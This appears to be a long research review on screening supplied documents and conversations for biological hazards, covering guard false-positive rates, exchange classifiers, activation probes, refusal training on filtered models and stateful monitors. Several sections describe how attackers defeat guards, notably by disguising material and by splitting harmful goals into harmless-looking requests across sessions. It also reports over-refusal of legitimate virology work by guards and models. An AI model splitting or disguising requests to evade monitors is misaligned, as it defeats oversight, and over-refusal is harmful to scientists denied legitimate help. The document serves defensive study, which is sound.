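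Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a similar trade-off with abusive language in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025). They had three general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters identify toxic, offensive or hateful sentences. Given sentences from one collection of online comments one at a time, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 30%. In longer texts, the models missed more harmful sentences but estimated the harmful share of the text more realistically. This supports scoring both the passages and the whole document, since each check can help correct the other's errors.

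Neither study tested scientific papers. The samples in *LongGuard* came from tests of harmful requests and responses, and those in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study came mostly from social media. A methods section has no insults or open threats for a guard to detect, and the models in the second study were worse at detecting implied abuse than explicit abuse. However, the text around a hazardous passage in a paper is usually on the same subject, and the guards in *LongGuard* did a few points better when the surrounding text was related to the harmful sample.

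Other tests leave much the same gap. *AprielGuard* (2025) includes a test of long documents and conversations, but the hidden content is malicious or manipulative text, not technical knowledge. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) is closer in subject, but it tests the generator's own judgement rather than a separate guard. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 61 routine tasks based on the scientific literature and 46 that conceal a biosecurity hazard. The test measures whether an AI agent notices the hazard without refusing the routine work.

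O'Brien and colleagues' test of their blocklist is still the most direct evidence on scientific documents. The blocklist caught nearly all the proxy papers but also flagged most of the harmless documents. The test shows that software can recognise undisguised material of this kind, but not that it can do so without many false alarms.

### How small error rates add up

Reading in pieces gives a guard many chances to make a mistake. If the guard wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless passages, and a session contains *n* passages with independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is:

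1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages, and a researcher uploads ten harmless papers of 20 passages each. The chance that the guard flags at least one of the 200 passages is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, so a service that blocks a session after any flag would interrupt about 18% of such sessions. To interrupt only 1% of them, the service would need a guard that wrongly flags no more than about one passage in 20,000.

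The *LongGuard* results suggest that 0.1% is optimistic. At the longest length, reading the text in 64 pieces gave an average false-positive rate of 34.9%, and reading it in 512 smaller pieces gave 75.5%. A short text read in one piece had a rate of 14.2%. The rise from one piece to 64 implies roughly 0.4% for each added piece, and at that rate more than half of the 200-passage sessions would trigger a flag. The false-positive rate might be even higher for ordinary documents, because the team had already used guards to remove any Wikipedia text that looked unsafe.

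Different rules for acting on a flag give very different results:

| Rule | Harmless sessions interrupted |
|---|---|
| Block if the guard flags any passage (0.1% false positives per passage) | 18% |
| Block only if it flags at least two passages | 1.7% |
| Judge each paper as a whole (0.1% false positives per paper) | 1.0% |
| Judge each paper as a whole (2% false positives per paper) | 18% |
| Escalate flagged passages to a check that clears 95% of false flags | 1.0% |

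Requiring two flags removes most of the interruptions, but it lets through a document with only one dangerous passage. Judging whole papers reduces the number of decisions from 200 to ten, but this benefit disappears if the guard is wrong about 2% of papers. The guard is also more likely to miss a short hazardous section when it judges it together with the harmless text around it.

Escalating flagged passages to a second check, an arrangement known as a cascade, keeps the detailed reading and makes a wrong flag less harmful. The guard wrongly flags an average of 0.2 passages per session, few enough that the second check can be much slower and more careful. The second check can't catch anything the guard missed, though, and it may wrongly clear some of the hazardous passages that the guard caught. Human reviewers would also find it hard to stay alert, because if one session in 10,000 really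 contained hazardous material, they would see about 1,800 harmless sessions for every hazardous one.

In practice, false flags cluster, because a guard that wrongly flags one page of a virology paper will probably flag the next page too. For a given error rate, this clustering means that fewer sessions contain a false flag, but the same people get them repeatedly. A lawyer or an engineer might never see one, while a virologist might see one in nearly every session.

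### Papers whose danger depends on the question

Even a guard that made no mistakes about content would have trouble with dual-use research, which people can use for good or harm. A harmless example would be a paper on which wall coatings a household mould grows on and which ones stop it. The same table would be useful to someone choosing bathroom paint and to someone who wants to ruin a neighbour's wall.

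When a paper is uploaded, the guard may not know what the user wants from it, because the user may not have asked anything yet. The first question might be about the paper's statistics and the fifth about how to encourage the mould to grow. Judging the paper by its worst possible use would block a great deal of ordinary science, while judging it by its most likely use would let nearly everything through. The guard could judge the paper again with each new question, but attaching documents to a question disrupted the judgments of the guards that She and colleagues tested.

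Experts also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Anthropic said it had found five cases in which researchers used its Claude models for pathogen-related work and tried to get around its restrictions, though it did not accuse them of planning weapons. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, objected in comments to *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were essentially basic biology, according to the Greek news report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* from Dnews. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can't be more consistent about such cases than the experts who label them.

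Marshall and colleagues divide biology into three sets. The narrowest contains knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should withhold from general users. The next contains dual-use research, which models should make available to verified scientists. The widest contains ordinary biology, including basic or widely known facts about risky subjects, and models should always answer questions about it. The first two sets require access tiers, which determine what material each user or session may reach. A service with these tiers could pass a paper for a verified laboratory but escalate the same paper for an anonymous user.

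The team wrote 542 prompts to test how 52 models handle the three sets. Most models answered more than 98% of the ordinary biology questions, and the main exceptions were the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused, but answered only 76.3% of the ordinary ones. Its mistakes were concentrated in subjects close to the dangerous ones. Vaccine researchers and public health laboratories also work on these neighboring subjects.

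Better safeguards don't always require this trade-off. When the team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the prompts it should have refused, up from 45.5%, and answered about as many ordinary questions as before. Nearly all its refusals now came from the service's interface, where none had before, which suggests that Google had added or tightened an external guard. However, the prompts contained questions but no supplied papers, and a paper contains more material that a guard could misclassify than a question does.

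Anthropic's experience with its Claude Fable 5 model gives some idea of how screening can hinder biomedical users. Classifiers check every request, and Anthropic may pass a flagged one to a less capable "fallback" model instead of refusing it. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company explains that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it release the model while it kept working on the safeguards. The broad classifier raised many false alarms. Silicon Canals reported that at launch Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without switching to the fallback model.

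Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* adds that this figure came from testing and followed several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules. The figure counts all fallbacks, so it is not a false-positive rate, and it doesn't separate uploaded papers from other requests. But it implies that Anthropic came to regard most of the earlier fallbacks as unnecessary. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model, so Fable 5 can't be used for some professional biology research and drug development.

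Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's knowledge or reasoning. It helps less when the danger is in a supplied document, because a weaker or filtered model can read the document too.

False alarms are also a bigger problem for users of a filtered model. If a guard blocks a vaccine researcher's paper, an ordinary model may still be able to help using what it learned in training. A filtered model is much less able to help, because the researcher was supplying the paper to make up for what the filter had removed.

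## Judging the answer together with what was supplied

A guard that runs after inbound screening can judge the answer itself, but an answer often makes sense only alongside the text it came from.

### Guards that see one side

Suppose a user uploads the paper on household mould from the previous section and asks which wall coating would ruin a neighbour's wall fastest. The generator replies, "The third one, applied twice." A guard that reads only the reply has no basis for blocking it, since the reply mentions neither mould nor walls. The harm comes from combining the reply with the question and a table in the paper. Such answers are common when people work with documents, because it is natural to write "step 4" or "the second method" when the text is already in the conversation.

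A guard that reads only the input has the paper and the question, but it has to allow or block the request before the generator answers. The generator might refuse, misread the table, give general advice about damp or pick out exactly the right row. It is especially hard to predict how well a filtered generator will use a paper on a subject it never learned. In live search, the guard may not even have the document, because it arrives after the guard has approved the question.

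Anthropic's first published system, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, has an input classifier that reads the prompt and an output classifier that reads the answer as the model generates it. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model produce example questions and answers for each kind. They trained both classifiers on these examples and many reworded and translated versions. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, and the service stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

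The input classifier prevented most of the harmful answers. On a sample of prompts from people trying to break the system, a model with ordinary refusal training gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. But most of these prompts were attempts to extract information already in the model, so the figures may not hold when the dangerous material is in a long document and the question about it is short and ordinary.

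Later testing at Anthropic found that attackers could sometimes get past this design by disguising harmful material so that a guard checking only one side of the exchange had trouble recognising it.

### How an exchange classifier works

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two guards with a single exchange classifier. It works as follows:

1. The classifier scores the prompt alone, so the service can block a request before the generator starts.
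2. While the generator writes, the classifier receives the new tokens in batches and scores the answer so far together with the whole conversation.
3. If a score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer.

Reprocessing a long conversation for every batch would be slow, so the software stores its earlier calculations and processes only the new tokens. The team's existing input classifiers also worked well on whole exchanges, so the team did not need to train a new kind of model. The new guard still needed 50% more computation than the old pair, because a larger model now processed the answers.

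The conversation that an exchange classifier scores includes pasted text, uploaded files and search results, provided the service gives them to the classifier in the form the generator received. In the mould example, the classifier would have the table and the question when it scored "The third one, applied twice." However, attached documents distorted the verdicts of the guards that She and colleagues tested. An exchange classifier can't avoid this problem by checking the question and the documents separately, because it would lose the context it needs.

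The classifier also can't take back words the user has already seen. It judges one conversation at a time, so a provider that wants to connect evidence across sessions needs a stateful monitor as well.

### Two failures against thirteen

Anthropic paid outside participants to attack both designs. Each participant looked for a single method for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure of the guard if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They set both guards to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so that neither had the advantage of being stricter.

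The earlier design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, or about 19 per million. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or about 9 per million. Four attacks on the earlier design got answers to all eight questions, and participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

Two failures are too few to establish much. If the queries were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate, given two failures in 226,000, would be about 1 to 32 per million. The earlier design's rate of 19 per million is well within that range. If the two designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time by chance.

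The uncertainty is larger than this because the queries were not independent. One participant might send thousands of variations on a single idea, and one especially skilled participant could change the result. The guards also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the earlier design and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, since earlier work suggested that the classifier matters more than the model it protects.

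### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive guard

Nearly all exchanges are harmless, so running a large classifier on every one wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first is about a third the size of the second and scores every exchange. The second scores only those the first flags, which were about 10% of traffic.

If the large classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about 0.33 units, and running the large one on a tenth of exchanges adds an average of 0.1. The total is 0.43 units, about 77% of it from the small classifier. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the compute further, to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier uses.

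As in any cascade, the first classifier's misses matter more than its false alarms. The team therefore set that classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, but it may still miss new ones.

### Reading the generator's own activations

By the time the generator writes an answer, it has already processed the conversation, and its activations contain information about the subject and the request. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses those activations directly, without processing the text again.

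At each token *t*, the probe calculates:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ)

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations, joined across layers, and *W* is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, *b*. The sigmoid function, σ, turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Training sets only *W* and *b* and leaves the generator unchanged.

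A single token can produce a misleading spike, for example when a harmless answer mentions an alarming word. During training, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores by averaging the latest 16:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +6. The +6 alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 scores, about −3.4, gives only 3%. Real harm usually lasts for many tokens, so it raises the average too. In use, the team instead takes a running average that gives older scores less and less weight, because the software then needs to store only one number.

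Another difficulty in training is that each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared part. The team instead gives most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. This lets the probe score the shared opening as harmless and still learn to react when the conversations diverge. The difficulty is especially relevant to supplied documents, because the same paper can be followed by an innocent question in one session and a dangerous one in another.

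In about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time when it used every layer, and more often when it used fewer. The probe did better than the small classifier from the first stage of the cascade and nearly as well as the large one. The probe and the large classifier made somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

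The team estimates that a probe reading every layer of one open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Long inputs may be a weak point. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in this test to 20,000 tokens, enough for perhaps two long papers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on offensive cybersecurity and found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Like Anthropic's team, they got the best results for the computing power used by pairing a probe with a separate language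 model. Google has since used their findings to deploy probes for Gemini.

### The production system

In Anthropic's final design, the first stage of the cascade is a probe that scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

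| Design | Serious failures | Queries in the attack test | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

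Together, the three designs that judge whole exchanges had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the earlier design, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour only about 4% or 5% of the time. This is better evidence than the comparison of two failures with thirteen, but the tests differed in more than the design. Between tests, Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions, and began giving participants sample questions with marking guides.

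The refusal figure for the final design comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran in shadow mode, recording which exchanges it would have refused without refusing them, and flagged 0.05% of them. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for one of their systems, but the Cunningham team's own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. The final design refuses slightly more than the single exchange classifier, so its main advantage over that classifier is that it needs less computation.

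The 0.05% also includes any harmful exchanges the guard caught, so it is not a false-positive rate. And an average over all users can hide a high refusal rate for a small group. If one request in a thousand came from a professional virologist, a guard could refuse half of those requests and no others, and its overall refusal rate would still be 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues saw refusals rise more on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

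Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found methods that worked across all the questions against the two-stage cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system, but the paper gives no separate results for them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford are more pessimistic, arguing that attacks that take little effort to find defeat even classifiers of this general kind. The attacks they cite date from 2025, before Cunningham and colleagues published their results.

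### Applying these guards to a filtered generator

Cunningham and colleagues do not report that any of the models they guarded were hazard-filtered. Participants in their tests tried to extract answers that an unprotected model could give from memory. The case for using an exchange classifier with a filtered generator therefore rests on how the classifier works, not on test results.

The argument is fairly strong in one respect, because a filtered generator gets most of its hazardous detail from the context, which an exchange classifier also reads. An attacker has to get first the material and then a useful answer past the classifier. With an unfiltered generator, a short question may be enough to draw out knowledge that isn't in the input.

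Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without training in a field will have to write out long reasoning to do difficult work there. A classifier that reads this reasoning would have much more evidence than a finished answer provides. They did not test this idea, and reading the reasoning would help less when a supplied paper states the answer directly.

Whether a probe would work is less clear, because a probe depends on what the generator represents internally. A model with no knowledge of virology may still have useful activations about it, since the model processes the words in a supplied document and can often answer questions about them. Circuit breaking also works on filtered models, which suggests that their activations distinguish the topic.

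Rathi and Radford provide more direct evidence. They trained a series of models on data with medical text filtered out, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. They trained a linear probe on each model to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The probes on the filtered models were only slightly worse than those on unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

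The probes did worse when they had to make distinctions within medicine. Using very small models (61 million parameters), the team tested whether a probe could tell neurology from infectious disease. Probes did much worse on models trained with individual medical tokens filtered out than on the unfiltered model, and also worse than on a model trained with whole documents filtered out. A guard needs to make even finer distinctions, such as between a vaccine study and a dangerous experiment on the same virus.

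A probe on a filtered generator may therefore be good enough to detect the topic and escalate the exchange, but a separate classifier should probably make the final decision. That classifier needs some knowledge of the field. A developer copying Anthropic's design should also reconsider the weighting of the final score, in which the probe counts for slightly more than half. The developer cannot reuse a probe trained on an unfiltered model, because it fits only that model's activations.

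### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer might also train the generator itself to refuse questions about the field it never learned. People have long worried that this can't work, since a model may need to know what is dangerous to recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this on their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters.

They compared an unfiltered model with models trained on data filtered in three ways. A document filter dropped whole documents about medicine. Loss masking left medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaced each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. Token removal had by far the largest effect. It produced a model that predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation, compared with about 30 times less for the document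 filter.

The team had already trained all four models to chat. They then trained them to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and a normal answer to everyday requests, and tested them on new examples of both:

- With token removal, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on everyday requests.
- With loss masking, it refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and also answered everyday requests normally.
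- With the document filter, it refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a field it knows little about, and its ignorance may even help. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to separate words it practised in training from words it did not. That would be easy after token removal, but may be harder after document filtering, which leaves some medical words scattered through other documents.

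*Deep Ignorance* also filters out whole documents, so given the last result, models trained that way might be harder to teach to refuse selectively. But consumer health questions are very different from hazardous biology, and the document-filtered model did somewhat better in a variation where the models only had to output a refusal signal.

None of these questions came with a document. If the model refuses because the words are unfamiliar, a technical paper full of unfamiliar words might make it refuse more often. That would block legitimate users too, much as circuit breaking does. The model might instead treat the paper as an ordinary reading exercise and answer. The experiment can't show which would happen.

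### Keeping the knowledge and restricting its use

Token inoculation takes the opposite approach. It keeps hazardous knowledge in the model but trains the model to use that knowledge only after a special marker. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026), of the Korean company NAVER, add the marker before hazardous sentences in a further round of pretraining. They then train the model to answer a set of hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. In normal use, the provider leaves the marker out.

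They compared this with plain refusal training and with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, they report these results:

| | Correct on WMDP biology, multiple choice | Correct on harmless subjects, multiple choice | Hazardous questions refused, written answers | Harmless virology questions refused, written answers |
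|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 87.9% | 30.1% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 94.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Token inoculation kept much more general ability than plain refusal training, but the model still refused nearly a third of the harmless virology questions when it had to write its own answers. That is a serious drawback for the scientists most likely to need those answers.

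Lee and colleagues also tested whether more knowledge of the field makes a model's refusals more precise. They varied the share of correct answers in the training examples from 30% to 100% and measured how much hazardous knowledge each model showed when the marker was present. Across 24 training runs, models that showed more of this knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

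This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a filtered model can learn refusal better than an unfiltered one, because the two experiments tested different distinctions. A model can separate medicine from everyday requests by noticing unfamiliar words, but it has to understand virology to separate a hazardous virology question from a harmless one. A developer who filters out a field may therefore get a model that can refuse all questions about the field but can't refuse only the dangerous ones.

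With the marker supplied, the inoculated model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than the original model did. A provider could use this as an access tier by adding the marker only in sessions with verified researchers. But if someone overcomes the inoculated model's refusal, it can answer from what it has already learned, whereas a filtered model still needs a document containing the knowledge. Lee and colleagues assume a hosted service and say that protecting released weights would require further defences. They did not test whether the inoculated model would still refuse if a user supplied a paper containing the answer.

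### Repeating a document and adding to it

When a supplied document contains hazardous material, a guard also has to consider how much the answer contributes. Suppose a user supplies a paper on an industrial glue. The generator could do several things with it:

| What the answer does | Example | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | States the setting temperature given in the paper | Little, if the user pasted the paper; the fact itself, if a search found it |
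| Selects or explains | Picks out the relevant steps and puts them in plain language | Help in understanding and using the paper |
| Combines | Joins the method to a result from another paper | A connection that neither paper makes |
| Adds | Explains why a joint failed in damp weather, which the paper does not discuss | Knowledge or reasoning from outside the paper |

One way to measure this is to divide the answer into claims and check whether the supplied text supports each one. Claims that the text supports count as repeated, and the rest count as added by the answer. The *Lost-in-the-Later* test described earlier uses the same rule.

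The exchange classifiers described above don't make this division. They give one score for the harmfulness of the exchange, which may be high whether the generator copied a dangerous passage or improved on it. To tell the two apart, a guard would need:

- everything the generator received, including tables and search results, with a record of who supplied each part;
- a way to match a claim to its source even when the wording has changed;
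- enough knowledge of the field to judge whether an added claim is correct and useful.

The last requirement rules out building the guard from a model with the same knowledge gap as the generator. A filtered guard might match claims to passages well enough, but it couldn't reliably tell an important addition from a trivial one.

Sharma and colleagues use a related method to grade the results of attacks. One language model lists the key points that an unprotected model would include, and another checks how many of them appear in an answer. A provider could check the supplied document against such a list, then check the answer, and count only the points that appear in the answer but not in the document. However, Sharma and colleagues found that their grading method had trouble separating harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on.

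Counting new claims would also miss some of the help a generator gives. An answer with no new claims may still be very useful to a beginner, because it picks three relevant sentences out of a 20-page paper and puts them in order. To account for this help, the guard would have to compare what the user could do with the paper alone with what they could do with the answer, and it can only estimate that difference from the conversation.

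Filtering reduces what the generator can add from memory, so a larger share of what it adds will be general reasoning or mistakes. Mistakes can still be harmful. Lee and colleagues had three language models check written answers for details that could help someone cause biological harm. The checkers found such details in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers, even though only 8.4% of its answers were correct. A guard that ignored every mistake made by a model that lacks hazardous knowledge could miss some of the most useful parts of an answer.

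## Harmless-looking fragments that add up over a conversation

An exchange classifier judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation, but sometimes no single answer is worth refusing. Suppose the person who wants to ruin a neighbour's wall never mentions the neighbour. They ask which moulds grow on plaster, what humidity those moulds prefer, how long damp takes to lift paint and which humidifiers run quietly. These are ordinary household questions, but together the answers form a plan. Splitting a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless is called decomposition.

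Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it formally. If *h* is the harmful goal and *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ are the user's requests, two conditions hold:

- Together, the requests are enough to achieve the goal: *q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*
- No request is enough by itself: *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*

The second condition doesn't guarantee that each request looks harmless. A question about how to damage a wall without the owner noticing isn't a complete plan, but a guard could reasonably stop it. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, under which a guard should allow each request when it sees that request alone. They count an attack as successful once one party has collected every part the task needs.

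### Where the parts come together

Either the generator or the user can combine the fragments. A user might paste a table from a paper on mould into the model's context, then a paint manufacturer's data sheet, then the measurements of a room, and ask which wall would fail first. None of the documents is dangerous, and the generator combines them. Alternatively, the user can ask separate questions, perhaps in separate sessions, and combine the answers in a notebook that no guard will check.

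The open-book test suggests that hazard filtering offers little protection when the user supplies the fragments. A filtered generator may be worse at combining several documents, since that takes background knowledge. Everything it combines must also be in one context, where a guard can read it.

Filtering should help more when the user combines the answers, because each answer then depends on what the model knows. The best evidence comes from *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), which describes a set of tests called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues paired a weak model that would answer anything with a stronger one that refused harmful questions. Splitting a question raised accuracy when the strong model would have refused the whole question, but lowered it when the strong model would have answered directly. They conclude that the gain comes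 from the strong model's answers, not from the splitting itself.

Hazard filtering should make this kind of decomposition harder, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge has less to contribute. This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have tested decomposition on a model filtered for the relevant subject. If it is right, filtering is most useful against the attacks that guards are least able to stop, because the provider can't see the final assembly.

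How much filtering helps depends on what the fragments are. A filter removes specialised documents but leaves ordinary science, which harmless-looking questions are often about, so it would do nothing about the four questions on mould and damp. It would help if at least one necessary fragment were a specialised fact that the user could not find elsewhere. A generator with a search tool might fetch that fact, but the document containing it would then enter the session, where inbound screening could catch it.

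### Guards that judge one message at a time

Brown and colleagues also measured how well guards recognise parts of harmful questions. They had a language model rewrite questions from WMDP to be harder and more clearly harmful. They kept only the rewritten questions that safety-trained models refused, that weak models got wrong, and that several strong models without refusals answered identically. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates passed, including 50 questions on biology. The guard had to distinguish parts of these questions from parts of the original WMDP questions, which models answer freely.

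The team scored the guards by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a guard gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect guard gets 1. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. Training it on examples from the same source raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

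The parts are hard to detect partly because each may be harmless on its own. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that work with databases, file storage and messaging systems. A language model split each task into three to nine parts. Three guard models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. Human labels for 150 parts matched each guard's at least 94% of the time, so the guards were not overlooking obvious harm.

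Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when given them in parts. Splitting the tasks raised the share that these six completed in full from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The agents began each part with an empty conversation, so they had little chance to notice the pattern. Kothamasu and colleagues did not test a monitor that remembers earlier parts.

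### Whether a filter on single messages can ever be enough

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that better guards of this kind can't solve the problem. They write a harmful text as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where each *e* is a piece that the filter permits and *S* is the structure that joins the pieces. The argument has four steps:

1. A user can divide any harmful text into smaller pieces.
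2. If the pieces are small enough, the filter has to permit them. In the extreme case they are single letters, which every useful model must be able to write.
3. The user can request each piece in a separate conversation, so the filter never sees the other pieces or the structure.
4. The user joins the pieces.

A filter that checks each message separately therefore cannot guarantee that users won't obtain a harmful combination. A provider could restrict the model to a fixed list of approved inputs and outputs, but that would make it little more than a lookup table, and someone would still have to check every combination of them.

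The argument is convincing about guarantees, but it is of little use for judging how much help the user gets. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the user has to know the structure and which pieces to ask for. Someone who can assemble a dangerous text letter by letter already has the text. In practice, the pieces that matter are large enough to teach the user something but small enough to pass the filter, and some subjects will have many more of these than others.

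The paper also notes that a user might learn from the model itself how the pieces fit together. A hazard-filtered generator may not know this, in which case the user would have to work it out. This too is an inference that needs testing.

An imperfect guard can still be worthwhile. Asking for smaller pieces takes more skill and more requests, and each extra request gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, but only if the guard keeps a record of earlier requests. Glukhov and colleagues expect guards that combine several sources of information to remain vulnerable to this kind of attack. They recommend borrowing from computer security, which uses access controls and user monitoring to limit risks it can't eliminate.

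### What a stateful monitor sees and remembers

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor, with or without a memory, by three choices:

- **View:** which messages it reads. It might read only the user's messages, only the generator's, or everything, including tool results.
- **Cadence:** how often it gives a score, such as after every message or only after the generator's.
- **Scoring:** how it turns what it has read into a number.

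The monitor raises its first flag at the earliest message *t* whose score σₜ reaches a threshold θ:

first flag = min {*t* : σₜ ≥ θ}

With a lower threshold, the monitor catches more harm but also interrupts more harmless users. The designer also has to decide what the monitor stores between scores, and every option has a drawback.

| What the monitor keeps | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | Nothing is lost | High computing cost, and harmless text can drown out the evidence |
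| The latest messages | Low cost | Older evidence disappears |
| The most suspicious messages | Early evidence survives a long conversation | Heavy users collect suspicious-looking messages by chance |
| A running summary | Compact | The summary may omit a detail that matters only later |
| A checklist of what the user has obtained | Repetition and small talk add nothing | Experts have to write the list in advance |

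In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues present a monitor that judges, after each user request, whether the requests so far point to a harmful goal. In testing, they credit the monitor for a flag raised at any point up to the request that makes the goal achievable.

Brown and colleagues instead selected up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history of up to 400, and had a language model judge the user from those. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. The trained version of Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, perhaps because connecting the evidence takes a more capable model. Both became much less reliable when harmless prompts made up most of a harmful user's history.

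Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, replace the record of messages with a checklist. Experts first list the components of each kind of harmful project. After every session, the monitor marks the components that the user obtained:

new record = old record OR latest session

The monitor counts each component once, when the user first obtains it, and flags a user who has collected a set share of the components for any one project. Isak and Dressman record what the model produced, not the user's reason for wanting it, because anyone can claim a good reason. The weakness is that components never come off the list, so a plasterer who uses the service for long enough will have asked about mould, humidity, paint and humidifiers, and could be flagged.

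### Flagging harm at the right moment

A flag raised after an agent has sent stolen data to someone comes too late to recall it, but a flag on the first message interrupts a user who has done nothing wrong yet. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this timing, using about 6,200 traces, or records of conversations between a user, an agent and the agent's tools. Some traces involve decomposition and others prompt injection, and the benchmark also includes harmless traces and traces in which the agent refuses. The decomposition traces use the tasks of Yueh-Han Chen's team, in which each harmful goal has three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven.

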